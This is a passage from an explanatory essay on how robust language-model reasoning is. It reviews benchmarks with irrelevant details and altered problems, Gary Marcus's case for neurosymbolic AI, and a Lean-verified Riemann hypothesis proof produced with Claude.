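Adults make this mistake too. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) asked people online how much Joey spent on a pack of chips, and listed the prices of water ($1.05), chips ($0.75) and gum ($1.70). Only 58% gave the price of the chips, while 37% added all three prices. In another question, Billy has 28 pens and gives away 9 pencils, and 27% subtracted the pencils from the pens. Needless calculations like these made up 91% of all errors across the experiment's six questions.

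Lawson and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that people used the numbers because they thought the experimenter meant them to. They had 602 participants choose the three prices themselves from a menu before reading the chips problem. Even so, 53% of those who chose from round numbers and 68% of those who chose from less round ones added the prices up. Participants could still have wondered why the question mentioned water and gum, but the prices carried no hint from the experimenter. Lawson and colleagues think that numbers prompt people to start a familiar calculation before working out what the problem describes. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the models' failure in much the same way.

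These results undermine the inference that a person or model misled by an irrelevant detail is incapable of reasoning. Most adults who subtract pencils from pens could explain the difference if someone pointed it out. They took a shortcut on this occasion, and a model that makes the same error may have done no more than that. However, the participants were answering quickly for a small payment. People who write out every step, as the models did, would be a better comparison, and they would probably do better than o1-preview on the inflation question.

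### Distracting text and newer reasoning models

Yang, Huang and colleagues later gained more control over the irrelevant material by generating grade-school problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which. They could add a chosen number of irrelevant quantities and check each step of a solution. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that errors increased with the number of irrelevant quantities, and faster on problems with more steps. The extra material led models to choose wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with difficult distractions made models more robust, even on kinds of problem outside the training set. This counts against Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that such training cannot fix the weakness.

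Reasoning models resist irrelevant details better, but not completely. On Bengali word problems with added irrelevant details, the small reasoning model Qwen 3-8B had the highest accuracy of the models tested in *DAGGER* (2026), but its accuracy still fell by 14.2 to 19.9 points. Some reasoning models do much better on pure logic problems, where a rule either applies or doesn't. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), two small ones, phi-4-reasoning-plus and qwen3.5-9b, solved every four-step problem even with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Another, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, so training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will resist them.

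Stronger models can lose accuracy even when the added text has nothing to do with the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, after adding a random document, an unrelated chat or a misleading passage written to resemble the problem.

| Model | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
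|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Gemini's losses amount to one or two problems. DeepSeek's much larger loss with the misleading passage looks more like the GSM-NoOp failures. But the conversational objection cannot explain the loss with a random document, since nobody would think that such a document changes the answer to a competition problem.

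One possible cause is that the models stop thinking sooner. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that putting a long passage of Shakespeare before an olympiad problem cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its average chain of thought from about 24,000 tokens to 12,000. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.5% to 67.8% and also wrote far less. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave almost the same results. These models may be skipping some of their usual working when the prompt is long, which is a different failure from using an irrelevant detail in the calculation, such as subtracting the five small kiwis.

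## Was Gary Marcus right, and what have reasoning models changed?

Gary Marcus saw GSM-Symbolic as new evidence of a weakness he had been describing since 1998. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (October 2024), he grouped Apple's results with several older failures. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had got similar results with distracting text in 2017. Subbarao Kambhampati's team had found that OpenAI's o1 planned fairly well on small problems but got worse as the problems grew. Language models, including o1, also did worse at multiplication as the numbers got longer, and they broke the rules of chess. Marcus acknowledged that the chess evidence was anecdotal but thought the overall pattern was too broad and systematic to dismiss as individual errors.

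These tasks depend on rules that work for any input. The method for long multiplication is the same for three digits as for ten, and a calculator gets both right. Marcus calls the use of such rules symbol manipulation, in which a system represents knowledge as variables and operations on them, as in algebra. In his view, standard neural networks do not learn this reliably, so they do well on cases like those in their training data and fail on others. He concluded that nobody can build reliable agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) on models whose answers change when an irrelevant word changes. He also argued that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic machinery, is "likely a necessary condition for going forward".

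That argument contains three claims that need different evidence. The first is that models are unreliable, which error rates can show directly. The second is that they lack abstract reasoning. This depends on how they reach their answers, and error rates are only indirect evidence of that, because someone who understands a method can still make mistakes. The third is that neural networks need added symbolic machinery, a prediction about engineering that would be refuted if a network became reliable through training alone. Apple's experiments directly support only the first claim, and only for models from 2024 or earlier.

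### How the claims grew stronger

Marcus quoted a thread on X by Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author. Farajtabar wrote that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning", and that the models' pattern matching was so fragile that "changing names can alter results by ~10%". The paper's results are milder, since changing names affected the models' performance less than changing numbers did.

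The 10% probably refers to the gap between a model's best and worst sets. With Apple's standard deviations of one to two points for changed names, that gap would typically be about 4.5 to 9 points across 50 sets. Such a gap does not mean that new names reduced the model's accuracy by 10%.

Some press coverage went further. Slashdot's *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability* reproduced an AppleInsider blog report that presented Marcus's sentence about reliable agents as the study's conclusion, although the Apple team had not tested any agents. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* stayed closer to Farajtabar's thread, including his view that more data and computing power would produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners".

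The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a more moderate position that month in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*. She noted that the best models, such as GPT-4o, lost very little accuracy when names and numbers changed, though irrelevant details misled even them. She also pointed out that the Apple team had not tested people, and guessed that many people would be affected too but could correct themselves by thinking carefully, which models perhaps could not. She also criticized the many people who had taken good results on the original benchmark as proof of reasoning without asking for tests of robustness.

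Mitchell also described research suggesting that a model can reason and rely on memory at the same time. Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy had models decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, as it would if a model followed the right procedure but sometimes made mistakes. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, so memory helped too. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning mixes memorization, a preference for probable answers and error-prone reasoning. Mitchell herself said there was "no consensus about the conclusion".

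### Changed numbers

Reasoning models have largely overcome the effect that gave GSM-Symbolic its name. Apple's data already showed signs of this, with o1-preview's accuracy staying above 92% however many relevant clauses a problem had. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested in *MATH-Perturb* whether such stability extends to harder mathematics. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition questions, and wrote two new versions of each. The simple version usually just has new numbers and can be solved by the original method. The hard version looks almost the same but needs a different and more difficult method.

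| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The three reasoning models, at the top of the table, lost almost nothing on the simple versions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost five or six points, but with 279 problems, some of that drop could be chance.

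Not every reasoning model is this stable. Developers often make smaller ones by distillation, training them to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that the accuracy of distilled models fluctuated strongly when only the numbers in a simple problem changed, while the accuracy of o1-preview and o3-mini fluctuated much less. Accuracy can also fall when unfamiliar symbols replace familiar ones. On the abstract puzzles of *A2RBench* (2026), this change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 6.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 5.1. These losses are substantial because both models solved at most about a quarter of the symbolic puzzles.

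Averages can also hide failures on particular versions of a problem. Apple filled in its templates at random, but Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that give each model the most trouble. They scored each version by how unusual the model's internal state was while it answered:

difficulty = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is a list of numbers that summarizes the activity in one layer of the network over the whole answer. μ and Σ are the average and covariance of h over about 200 correct answers to other versions of the template. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions and repeats this for 15 rounds.

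On the versions this search explored, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower than on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 2.2% lower on random versions. The search increased Llama-3.2-3B's drop from 9.7% to 17.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3% even with the search. Random testing can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. However, a search for failures will find some in any imperfect solver, and these results don't show how often a user would meet one. Mondorf and colleagues tested seven models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model. They also mistakenly describe GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 as adding irrelevant sentences, but the added clauses are relevant and change the answer. The mistake doesn't affect their results, because they used only the basic GSM-Symbolic templates.

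High scores on GSM-Symbolic are weaker evidence of reasoning now than they were in 2024. Apple put the templates online, so newer models may have trained on them. The software package Reasoning Gym can also fill the templates with new values on demand, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses the package for research on reinforcement learning. When Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on difficult versions of some templates, its accuracy on templates it had not trained on rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. Strong models also have little room to improve on the benchmark, since even GPT-4o scores about 92% in *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025).

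### Changed conditions

Reasoning models do much worse when a problem looks familiar but needs a different method. In one of Huang and colleagues' original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations one after another, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

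The hard versions are more difficult by design, so misapplied techniques do not explain all of the 14-to-16-point drops in reasoning models' scores. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to problems it had solved in an easier version, and attributed 40% of them to memorized techniques. On that estimate, o1-mini misapplied a memorized technique on at most about 9% of the hard problems.

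Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found far larger drops on easier questions. They collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. In one original, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the modified version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The team excluded changes that affected only the numbers because they believed models already handle those well.

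| Model | Original | Modified | Modified, told to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Extended thinking did not help Claude with the modified problems. But asking how many hours the cars will take to meet implies that they will meet, so a person might also suspect a typing error. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally. Scores rose only modestly. However, 32 of the text problems have no solution, and the guarantee may have encouraged models to look for one. The team also chose original problems that leading models could already solve, so some decline was likely. Neither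 issue seems enough to explain drops of more than 50 points.

These results support Marcus's view that models generalize best to cases that resemble their training data. The models may still be able to reason abstractly, since o1-mini solved more than three quarters of Huang and colleagues' hard versions. The newest models in both studies date from early 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Longer calculations and puzzles

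Language models have become much better at long multiplication since Marcus used it as an example. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting but 14.2% at its lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2% at its highest and 20.6% at its lowest. Working through the steps can therefore bring a model close to a calculator's accuracy, but only some models do it well.

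Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reported that Claude solved fewer than 80% of puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, and that giving models the solution method did not help. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that machines should be more reliable. The main rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the largest puzzles need more text than the models could output, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also thought that models were running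 out of output tokens. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismissed the rebuttal as an error-ridden joke written by AI. The rebuttal is still right that some puzzles were unsolvable, and failing those cannot count against a model. Output limits are a weaker explanation for Claude's failures with eight discs, because the shortest solution has only 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A constant error rate per move does not explain them either, because a model that solves 80% of seven-disc puzzles, which take 127 moves, should solve about 64% of eight-disc ones.

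### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof was more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

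The proof shows that a system built around a language model can help produce a long, valid argument that nobody had found before. Claude could not have copied it from its training data, although many of its steps may resemble earlier work. The proof meets Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of logical reasoning, since it reaches a new goal by logical steps. Their hypothesis that language models cannot reason this way is therefore hard to maintain for current models, at least when they work with a person and a proof checker.

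It is less clear how much credit belongs to Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He believes current AI could not have done it alone. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

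The proof is not evidence that Claude is consistent on easy problems. Lean rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again, so a finished proof contains none of the failed attempts. Lean also cannot check whether a model has understood a word problem. It would accept the models' wrong answer to the kiwi problem, because 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 = 185 is correct arithmetic. And a correct proof does not show whether the network represents variables and rules internally, as Marcus thinks abstract reasoning requires, or produces the proof some other way.

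### Do code and proof checkers vindicate Marcus?

Marcus believes that recent progress supports his case for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he described Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic and called it "massive vindication for me personally". Leaked source code showed that a conventional program surrounds the language model, including a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. He also counts Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, along with any model that runs code to get an answer.

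Symbolic tools help. Phi-2's drop on GSM-Symbolic, for example, disappeared when it wrote code. Marcus also cites a robotics study from Tufts University in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved 95% of three-block Tower of Hanoi tasks, while the best purely neural model solved 34%. The hybrid also solved 78% of tasks in a four-block version it had not seen, while the neural models solved none. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid specifically for this task.

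Such tools do not fix everything. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* cites work by Shrestha and colleagues suggesting that larger numbers often damage a model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. If so, having a tool do the calculations is not enough. Marcus also still said in April that Claude Code makes plenty of mistakes and cannot be trusted. By his own standard, his 2024 claim that nobody could build reliable agents on language models still holds, even though he now calls Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model.

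None of this shows that symbolic machinery is necessary. Claude Code's success would be evidence for that only if the same model did much worse without the surrounding program, and Marcus offers no such comparison. His definition is also very broad, since almost any software built around a language model contains if-then rules. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that symbolic machinery is not necessary. They did not let models use a code interpreter or any other tool, and o1-mini still solved 95% of the competition problems that had been changed in simple ways. The network had learned to apply a method to new numbers, although it was still much less dependable when the method itself had to change.

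Marcus has been more cautious about the mathematical breakthroughs. He argues that the Riemann proof relied heavily on Lean, which he describes as symbolic AI, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. He doubts that the approach will carry over to fields such as medicine or business, where no program can check an answer so strictly. In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that they could be a step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed whether its model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it or revised it repeatedly. The case for a hybrid is stronger if the model needed Lean's corrections to find the proofs than if it found them by itself and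 Lean only confirmed them.
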